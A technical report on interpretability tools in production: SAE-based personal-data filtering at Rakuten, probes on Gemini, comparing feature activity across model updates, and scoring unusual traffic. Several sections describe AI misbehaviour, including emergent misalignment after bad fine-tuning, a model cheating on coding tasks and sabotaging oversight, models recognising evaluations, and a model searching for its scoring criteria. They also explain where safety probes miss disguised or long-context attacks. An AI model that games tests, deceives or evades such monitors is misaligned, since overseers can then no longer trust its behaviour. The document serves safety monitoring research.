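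That detail need not include activations. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that the activations for its training data, from five layers of Qwen3-8B, would take up 103 terabytes. Storing them was too expensive, so vLLM recomputed them whenever training needed them. An operator can likewise store only the token IDs of sampled conversations and recompute the activations later. A token ID takes four bytes, about a two-thousandth of the raw activation at one layer, and a rerun recovers every layer, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The operator needs to keep the exact model version and any steering settings, and to have permission to store what users wrote.

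## Rakuten's personal-data filter: sparse features on live messages

Rakuten, an internet company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, runs an SAE on the messages people send to its AI agents. A classifier uses the feature activations to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from October 2025, calls this the first known use of SAEs in a company's language model guardrails.

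Goodfire and Rakuten built the filter and ran the tests themselves, and Goodfire sells the platform they used. In their tests, the classifier using SAE features did better on real messages than classifiers using raw activations, though most other studies have found the opposite.

### How the filter labels a message

The filter doesn't use the activations of the model that answers the user. It runs a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, only to read its activations. One aim is to keep personal data from reaching outside model providers, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, so the check has to happen before the main model receives the message. It has four steps:

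1. The software cuts the message into chunks of up to 128 tokens.
2. Llama processes each chunk, and the filter takes the residual stream after layer 12 at every token.
3. The SAE's encoder turns each vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 feature activations, most of them zero.
4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, labels each token as a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

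In the tests, neighbouring chunks shared 32 tokens, so an address cut off at the end of one chunk could appear whole in the next. For long messages, this overlap adds about a third more tokens to process. Short chunks also help because activation norms grow with context length, which can make a probe trained on shorter text less accurate.

The SAE is a BatchTopK variant. The filter ranks feature activations across the tokens of one sequence, so other users' messages can't change the result. This ranking replaces the usual fixed threshold.

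Rakuten needed to label every token so it could remove personal data precisely, which is harder than deciding whether a message contains any. Goodfire's Mark Bissell said in a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that the way Japanese text splits into tokens had caused many bugs.

### Synthetic training data and real tests

To avoid training on customers' personal data, Goodfire used examples written by a language model. Goodfire also had no access to Rakuten's production data, so it couldn't know in advance how the examples would differ from real messages. The tests used three sets of English and Japanese text:

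- synthetic messages like those in the training data
- a mixture of these and synthetic messages that imitated the format of real traffic and how rare personal data is in it
- real messages from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data

Goodfire focused on recall, the share of personal data that the filter finds, because a missed address is worse than a word removed by mistake. It counted whole items, such as a full address, in two ways: an exact match requires the filter to mark exactly the right tokens, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them as any kind of personal data.

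Neither exact match nor partial match quite measures how much personal data the filter misses. Suppose an address has eight tokens. A filter that marks only five of them scores a partial match, but the other three could include the house number. If the filter marks all eight and the comma after them, it hides the whole address but fails the exact match.

Goodfire plots recall for the three test sets but does not list the values. The ranking was as follows:

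| Method | Input | Compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probes (decision trees) | Raw activations | Worse, with a much larger drop on real messages |
| Attention probe | Raw activations | Worse on real messages, but better than the ordinary probes |
| Attention probe | SAE features | Also worse on real messages |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Text | Equal on exact matches, better on partial matches |

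An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's activations. Goodfire trained DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task. It scored higher on partial matches and tied on exact ones, so Rakuten could probably have had a filter at least as accurate without running an 8B model or an SAE. DeBERTa may have done better because it reads the text on both sides of a token, while Llama reads only what comes before it.

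Goodfire agrees that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues that an operator who already runs the second model can add another probe with very little compute and without affecting the existing ones. A fine-tuned model would need more training for each new kind of data, which could make it worse at the old kinds. For personal data alone, ready-made classifiers now exist, such as Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), a small model that also reads in both directions. It has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so it needs no chunking, and operators can adjust the balance between missed data and false alarms.

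### The 96% score and the cost ratios

Goodfire also compared the SAE probe with prompting a language model to find the personal data. With Llama 3.1 8B used for both methods, the probe reached an F1 score of 96% and the prompted model reached 51%. Part of this 45-point gap comes from training, because the probe was trained on labelled examples while the prompted model was given only instructions. The fine-tuned DeBERTa also scored well, which suggests that training could account for a large part of the gap.

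Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but the probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini (15 times, according to Goodfire's customer story) and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. These ratios depend on 2025 prices, and they aren't evidence for SAEs, because a probe on Llama's raw activations saves just as much.

### Studies that found no advantage for SAE probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam and recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured it on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the choices. If SAE probes were useful, adding them should have improved the average test result.

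With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or wrong labels, all conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets and unseen jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, but about 20 could. On the new data, those features did distinctly worse than the linear probes, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

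Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did much worse on the new data than probes on the original activations. The reconstruction error must therefore have contained information about harmful intent that no choice of features could recover.

Researchers can check this kind of loss more directly on artificial data, where they know which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. But the probes were trained on up to two million activations from the same source as the test data, so the result doesn't cover cases where an operator's training data differs from live traffic.

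### Why Rakuten's result might differ

Goodfire was surprised by its result and offers four explanations. The first is that moving from synthetic to real messages is a larger change than earlier studies had tested. Nobody has measured these changes on a common scale, but Kantamneni and colleagues did test a large one by translating the test texts into another language. One of their SAE features detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 in French because it didn't fire on the French phrase. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that ordinary probes trained on synthetic conversations worked well on varied real ones, so synthetic training data doesn't necessarily make ordinary probes fail.

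The variety of the synthetic data may matter more. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding more examples of the same kind stopped improving probes, but adding new kinds kept helping.

Goodfire's second explanation is dictionary size. Its SAE has 8 times as many features as the model has dimensions, while most earlier work used a factor of about 32. A larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features, and a small training set may not cover them all. Most of the evidence goes against this explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs with factors as low as about 4.6 and found that size made little difference. In Goodfire's own Japanese test, the SAE probe still did better with a factor of 32. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a larger SAE did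 perform worse on Gemma-2-9B, but it also had fewer active features per token, which Kantamneni and colleagues found harmful in itself.

The third explanation is that Rakuten's task requires a label for each token, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. This is plausible because a phone number is a concrete pattern in a known place, while harmful intent is spread over a whole request. Smith and colleagues also observe that SAEs' few successes mostly involve simple concepts. But nobody has compared the two kinds of task using the same SAE and the same probes.

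Goodfire's own tests give some support to the fourth explanation, language. On synthetic data, SAE probes beat ordinary ones in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese, so it could include features for Japanese names and addresses. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the three results aren't strictly comparable.

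In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire's Myra Deng gave noisy data as another reason. She said ordinary probes had done better in many of Goodfire's other projects, particularly with good datasets. Goodfire tested the effect of noise by mislabeling the type of up to half of the personal-data tokens. SAE probes generally held up better, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their labels and found no such advantage.

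The type of classifier could explain this disagreement, although Goodfire doesn't list it as a possible reason. In the noise tests, nearly all of Goodfire's probes were random forests, while Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up all its inputs with learned weights. Each decision tree in a random forest usually splits on one input at a time. This suits SAE features, because a single feature may track addresses. In raw activations, a concept is usually spread over many dimensions, so a tree needs many splits to detect what a single weighted sum can detect.

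Goodfire tried logistic regression on raw activations, but XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, did better, and the published comparison uses XGBoost and a random forest. If Goodfire chose the classifier by its score on synthetic data, logistic regression might still have done better on real messages. The attention probes, which do use weighted sums, held up better than the tree-based classifiers on raw activations but still did worse than the SAE probe, so the choice of classifier probably explains only part of the difference.

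A weak baseline had already made SAE probes look better than they were. Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through an attention probe.

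### Using features to check the training data

Readable features can still help an operator find out what a probe has learned. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then corrected the data. In a dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature separated human from AI-written text fairly well but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

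A filter trained on synthetic messages could easily learn such accidental patterns. Goodfire says the features its probe uses are very interpretable, but has not published that analysis. Finding these patterns may not require an SAE either. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same punctuation problem.

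### Gemini's probes and long prompts

Google also runs probes on live traffic, but they read raw activations and need no SAE. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the prompt, and Google drew on the results for the probes it now uses in Gemini.

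The researchers trained mainly on short prompts and tested on long ones, some of which hid an attack request among whole code repositories. The long prompts from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its score across all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, because a hundred harmful tokens are only about 1/9,000 of a prompt that long.

An attention probe missed 88%, although it should avoid this problem by giving harmful tokens more weight. Its weights have to add up to one, so every extra token leaves less for the harmful ones. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a prompt of 900,000.

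Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but a long prompt gives them many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The probe they selected for further tests takes averages over short windows instead:

score = max over windows of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j)

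Here v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its attention weight, and each sum covers ten neighbouring tokens. One stray token has less influence than in MultiMax, and text outside the window has no influence.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
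| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive. The new design helped little with the disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the request as part of a story, and the selected probe still missed two in five of them.

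*Speculative Probing* (2026) found the same weakness when testing whether probes could tell if a document of up to 2,048 tokens contained personal data. A probe on a single averaged vector was right 72% of the time, while MultiMax made no mistakes on 100 test documents. Rakuten's filter avoids the problem because it labels each token separately.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a prompted language model, using two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and one in between goes to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The combination could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

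### A second model or the served model's own activations

Gemini's probes reuse activations that the served model already computes, while Rakuten runs a second model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these approaches at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, they trained classifiers to recognise requests for information on biological weapons, with about 70,000 synthetic prompts as training data.

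| Classifier | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Used for comparison |
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate model |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Last layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% model |

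Anthropic has not disclosed the model's design, so the figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative. The 0.1% figure is probably too high, since a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B would take about 8,000 operations per token, two million times fewer than the model itself. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors.

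At each token, the moving-average probe takes the mean of the token's score and the previous average, then uses the highest average in the prompt. When Kramár and colleagues tried this on Gemini, the probe missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues also used cheap classifiers to decide which prompts an expensive one should check:

total cost = first stage + share passed on × second stage

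If a probe adds 0.1% to the served model's compute and sends 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the checks add 5.1% in total, compared with 100% if the classifier checks every prompt. In the researchers' tests, this arrangement cut the compute used for checking more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, they didn't test attacks aimed at the probes, and a prompt that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

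By the same arithmetic, running all of Llama 3.1 8B as a second model adds about 11% to the compute of a 70B model and doubles that of another 8B model. An operator can avoid more than half of this extra compute by stopping after layer 12, since the filter doesn't need the later layers. An SAE probe on a served 8B model's own activations would add little beyond the encoder's compute, which is about 1.7% for an SAE the size of Goodfire's.

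Rakuten could not switch to the cheaper method of probing the served model, because a provider's model would have to receive the personal data before a probe could find it. A separate second model also stays the same when the operator replaces the main one, so its SAE and probes keep working, whereas any update to the served model can change the activations that its probes read.

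## From base model to chat model: how an update changes feature activity

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and human preferences. Later updates change the weights again. An operator who runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, using the same SAE for both, can see which features became more or less active. Because the prompts stay the same, a difference can't come from a change in what users ask.

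In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and adds few new ones.

### One SAE on two models

For each base model, the researchers trained TopK SAEs at three depths on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. The share of activation variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from pretraining data to chatbot conversations, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but either way the change of text had the larger effect.

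SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter of the training data. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

An old SAE might work on a new model simply because the activations hardly change. To test this, the researchers ran 10 million tokens of identical text through both models and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. That left 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They computed two ratios on these:

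explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 active features per token.

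The selection of tokens accounts for part of both results. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between the two activations is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length. An SAE with an error of 10% would therefore have an explained ratio of about 0.5 or less on every selected token. TopK can also swap weak features near the cutoff after a small change, and the paper gives no intersection ratio for tokens whose activations stayed similar. The ratios are good evidence that the SAE can handle changed activations, but we can't tell from them how many of the swapped features matter.

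### The refusal features

Galichin and colleagues looked for features that respond differently to harmful and harmless instructions in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and in the chat version, which refuses harmful ones. In each model, they subtracted each feature's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, at the last token before the answer. Only five features were among the 64 with the largest differences in both models.

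Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction with a weighted sum of each group's 64 decoder directions. The approximation from the chat model's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the one from the base model's features had 0.34. They then removed each approximation from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and added it on 100 harmless ones.

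| Features used | Safe answers to harmful prompts, direction removed | Refusals of harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| 64 from the chat model | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 from the base model | about 70% | under 5% |

Nearly all answers to the harmful prompts were safe before the intervention. The result is strong evidence that features in the base model's dictionary help produce refusals in the chat model. But it doesn't show which of the 64 features matter, and the paper reports no test with random features. The comparison also favours the chat model's features, because the refusal direction comes from the chat model's activations.

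The chat model's inputs used its usual template, while the base model's inputs used a plain text format, so some of the difference between the two lists could come from formatting. An operator can avoid this problem by comparing two chat versions with the same template.

### Running the comparison before an update

An operator could use the method as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, including ordinary ones as a control.
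2. Run them through both versions, recording feature activations with the same SAE at the same layer.
3. Check that the SAE reconstructs both versions about equally well.
4. Rank the features by how much they changed.
5. Have a person read the passages on which the top features fire.
6. Steer with the suspicious ones, turning them up in the old version and down in the new one, and compare the effect with that of random features.

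The steering test should include unrelated questions, since turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini also made its mathematics much worse.

For the ranking, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define the mean drift of feature i as:

d_i(θ; S) = E_(x,τ)∈S |f_i(x, τ; θ) − f_i^ref(x, τ)|

S is the set of prompts, x is one prompt and τ is a token position in x. θ stands for the new model's weights, f_i is the feature's activation, and f_i^ref is its activation in the reference model, normally the base model. E is the average over all tokens except template markers and padding. Ning and colleagues use the formula during training to penalise changes to features needed for earlier tasks, but it works equally well as a measurement.

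A simpler measure is the feature's new average activation minus its old one. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as this invented four-token example shows.

| Feature | Old activations | New activations | Change in average | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A now fires on entirely different tokens, but its average is the same. Features B and C look identical on both measures, although C fires on only one token. Recording the firing rate as well helps tell them apart.

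Computing mean drift requires the same tokens in both runs. If each version generates its own answer, the tokens don't match, so the operator can compare only averages, which are also affected by the differences between the answers. Feeding the same prewritten answer to both versions avoids this problem, but it leaves out anything the new version would have generated differently.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

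In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this kind of comparison to study a side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

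Their SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by the increase in average activation. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

Feature 10, which had the tenth-largest increase, was the most effective. It fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature alone perfectly separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones.

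The ten features ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by increase, so someone who read the top 100 would have found only four of them, and none in the top nine. Steering with every candidate found the other six, but that requires an automatic test for the behaviour, so the operator has to know what to look for.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in activity still had nothing to do with alignment. The researchers read the feature descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model, including some features whose activity had fallen. About 20% of the candidates induced misalignment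 when steered, and the size of a feature's increase didn't predict its effect.

Reading the descriptions helped the researchers choose features. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. At their best strengths, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. The researchers tried extra strengths for promising selected features, which gave the selected group a small advantage but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

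Reading feature activations is also slow. In June 2026, Anthropic researchers noted in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations. Many of these concern syntax or word choice.

### Whether the feature rises before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also trained models on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when just 5% of the examples were bad. Misalignment appeared in their evaluation only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

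The feature therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data than the evaluation did. The researchers trained a separate model on each mixture and measured it after training, so this result doesn't show that the feature responds earlier in time. The model trained on 5% bad data might never misbehave, but an operator could still treat the rise in feature activity as a reason to inspect the training data.

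In another case, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% for misalignment on the main evaluation, but the feature was more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did measure when a monitor's alarm came relative to misaligned behaviour within training runs. Their monitor uses seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, computed from contrasting system prompts. They checked the model every ten training steps. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The monitor was mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, when to run a full evaluation.

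It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while the best version using SAE features missed 31.8%. That SAE was a small one trained for the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about how a dictionary as large as OpenAI's would perform. Nghiem and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning can change a model a lot. In Llama, training on good advice about extreme sports moved the activations along the seven directions 72% as far as training on dangerous advice did, but it produced almost no misaligned answers. A large change is therefore a poor warning sign unless the operator also knows which features changed.

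### Comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies the method to a commercial model before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and checked that reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. It then compared an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked features by the change in their average activation.

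One set contained invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The feature for fake or suspicious content rose most on these scenarios. The ten features that rose most also included ones for word fragments and JavaScript code. Anthropic measured feature activity only on the prompts in this set, not on the model's responses, so the increase couldn't come from the model writing that it suspected a test.

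On the two control sets, feature activity barely changed for pretraining documents but changed a lot for ordinary chat questions. Most of the change on chat questions was in features for the format of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human".

Anthropic then tested whether the features affected behaviour. On 100 of the scenarios, the final model never misbehaved, and in over 80% it mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time, ten of them SAE features. Each time, the model mentioned testing less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, at a rate of 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour. Part of the model's improvement during training therefore probably came from recognising tests. But without steering, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

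An update may change features differently on test prompts than in real conversations, so a fixed set of test prompts may not show how features change in real use. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. An operator should include realistic conversations in the prompt set, with permission from the people who wrote them.

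For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic instead monitored SAE features throughout post-training. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where, for instance, the model being trained was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

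In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never trained the model directly on feature activations. Doing so could have taught it to avoid the features without changing its behaviour. The system card gives examples but no rate of missed cases. Unlike a fixed prompt set, this design can't separate changes in the model from changes in the transcripts, because both changed together.

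### When the SAE goes stale

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that any change in a frozen SAE's features reflects a genuine change in the model. That is true of the activations, but a feature's label may no longer fit. An SAE can become outdated because its reconstruction error grows, because the model's directions rotate, or because the model learns a concept that the SAE's dictionary lacks.

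Reconstruction error is the easiest thing to check. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an extreme example from the small model Pythia-160M, in which an SAE fitted to the final version failed on early checkpoints. An ordinary update should do far less damage, because that SAE decomposed the model's output matrix rather than its activations, and most of pretraining lay between the versions. The operator should measure the error on the same text before and after the update. A change in the number of active features is another warning sign with a threshold SAE, but not with a TopK SAE.

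Rotation can look like a change in activity. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, and the model's direction for the concept turns 45 degrees away from the encoder direction. Ignoring biases and other features, the pre-activation falls to 2 × cos 45°, or 1.41. The frozen SAE then outputs zero, although the concept is as strong as before. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) therefore measures rotation separately from the change in average activation, using the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new decoder directions:

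s_i = (d_i,old · d_i,new) / (‖d_i,old‖ ‖d_i,new‖)

Tracking how features change between model versions requires an SAE for each version, with matching features. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) describes a method called SAE-Track, which trains an SAE on a model's first checkpoint, then uses it as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, and so on. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the first one's training steps, and features usually keep their index numbers, so researchers can follow them over time.

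Xu and colleagues found that most feature directions in Pythia-410M rotated considerably during pretraining. They rotated slowly at first, then quickly towards their final positions, and then levelled off. Many kept rotating even after the feature's meaning had settled, so a feature's direction can change while its label stays the same. But the study covered only small models trained from random weights. A short fine-tuning run on a finished model probably rotates directions much less, as the results of Galichin and colleagues also suggest.

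A concept missing from the SAE is the hardest to notice. If it appears on one token in 10,000, the SAE could lose the entire activation on those tokens and the average error would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. One remedy is a crosscoder, which Anthropic's researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread. It learns one set of features from both versions of the model, with separate decoder directions for each version, and its training penalty encourages features that belong to only one. However, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

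Another option is to fine-tune the old SAE on the updated model, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in a preliminary report, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. An SAE trained from scratch would number its features differently. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features from different SAEs by how similarly they fire on the same samples, and accepts a pair only if the similarity is at least 0.5. An operator could transfer labels between matched features, but would still have to retrain any probes and measure normal firing rates again.

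## Live traffic: detecting shifts from feature activity

Between model updates, the prompts still change, as when users bring up new topics or an app starts sending transcripts full of speech-recognition errors. An operator can use SAE features to score how unusual a single prompt is for the model, or to compare all the traffic in one period with that in another.

### Scoring a single prompt

An SAE learns to describe the activations that a model produces on ordinary text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that on unfamiliar text it should need more features, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both. Their energy score adds the two signs together:

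F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the activation of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. Suppose the error equals the median and only one feature is active, with an activation of 2. If that feature fires on 10% of training examples, the score is 1 + 2 × 2.2 = 5.4. A second active feature that fires on 0.1% of examples, with an activation of 1, would add 6.9 and more than double the score.

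The researchers used only SAEs that can activate any number of features, because with TopK the count per token can't rise.

The cleanest test used a small GPT-2 model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories without typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how the text splits into tokens. When every word had a typo, the number of different features active in a story rose by nearly 30%. The average energy score was 528 for normal stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 600 for Shakespeare.

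Suresh and colleagues also compared the energy score with two older measures. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average normal activation, adjusted for the spread of normal activations, and entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. The table gives the AUROC for telling stories with typos from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
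|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Even a good score can produce many false alarms. With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the normal average caught 99.8% of the altered stories and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the normal ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 live prompts were this unusual, the operator would get 998 correct alarms and about 2,280 false ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would reduce the correct alarms to 886 and the false ones to about 200.

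### Feature counts and lost accuracy

Suresh and colleagues added typos to MMLU questions to test whether unfamiliar input also makes answers worse. They repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions that models saw in training. A dash marks a value that the paper plots without giving the number.

| Model and test | No typos | Typos in 5% of words | Typos in 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
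| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano, MMLU | 91.3% | 86.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF | 53.7% | – | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-CF | 65.3% | – | 59.5% |

Typos in the questions lowered Llama's accuracy and raised the number of active features, by up to 10% on MMLU-CF. The paper doesn't report whether, among questions with the same number of typos, Llama gets more wrong when more features are active, so an operator can't use a rise in feature counts to estimate the loss of accuracy. Part of the rise may also come from tokenisation, because a misspelled word usually splits into more tokens, which gives features more chances to fire.

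The loss depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama lost 16 points on MMLU with typos in 5% of words, but only 7 points on MMLU-CF with typos in 75%. It may have memorised some MMLU questions, in which case a typo could disrupt its recall without making the question harder to understand.

Feature counts predicted successful jailbreaks only moderately well. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded. The successful prompts activated more features at their last token, but a classifier that used only the number of extra features was 67.8% accurate at separating successes from failures.

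### Choosing fine-tuning data

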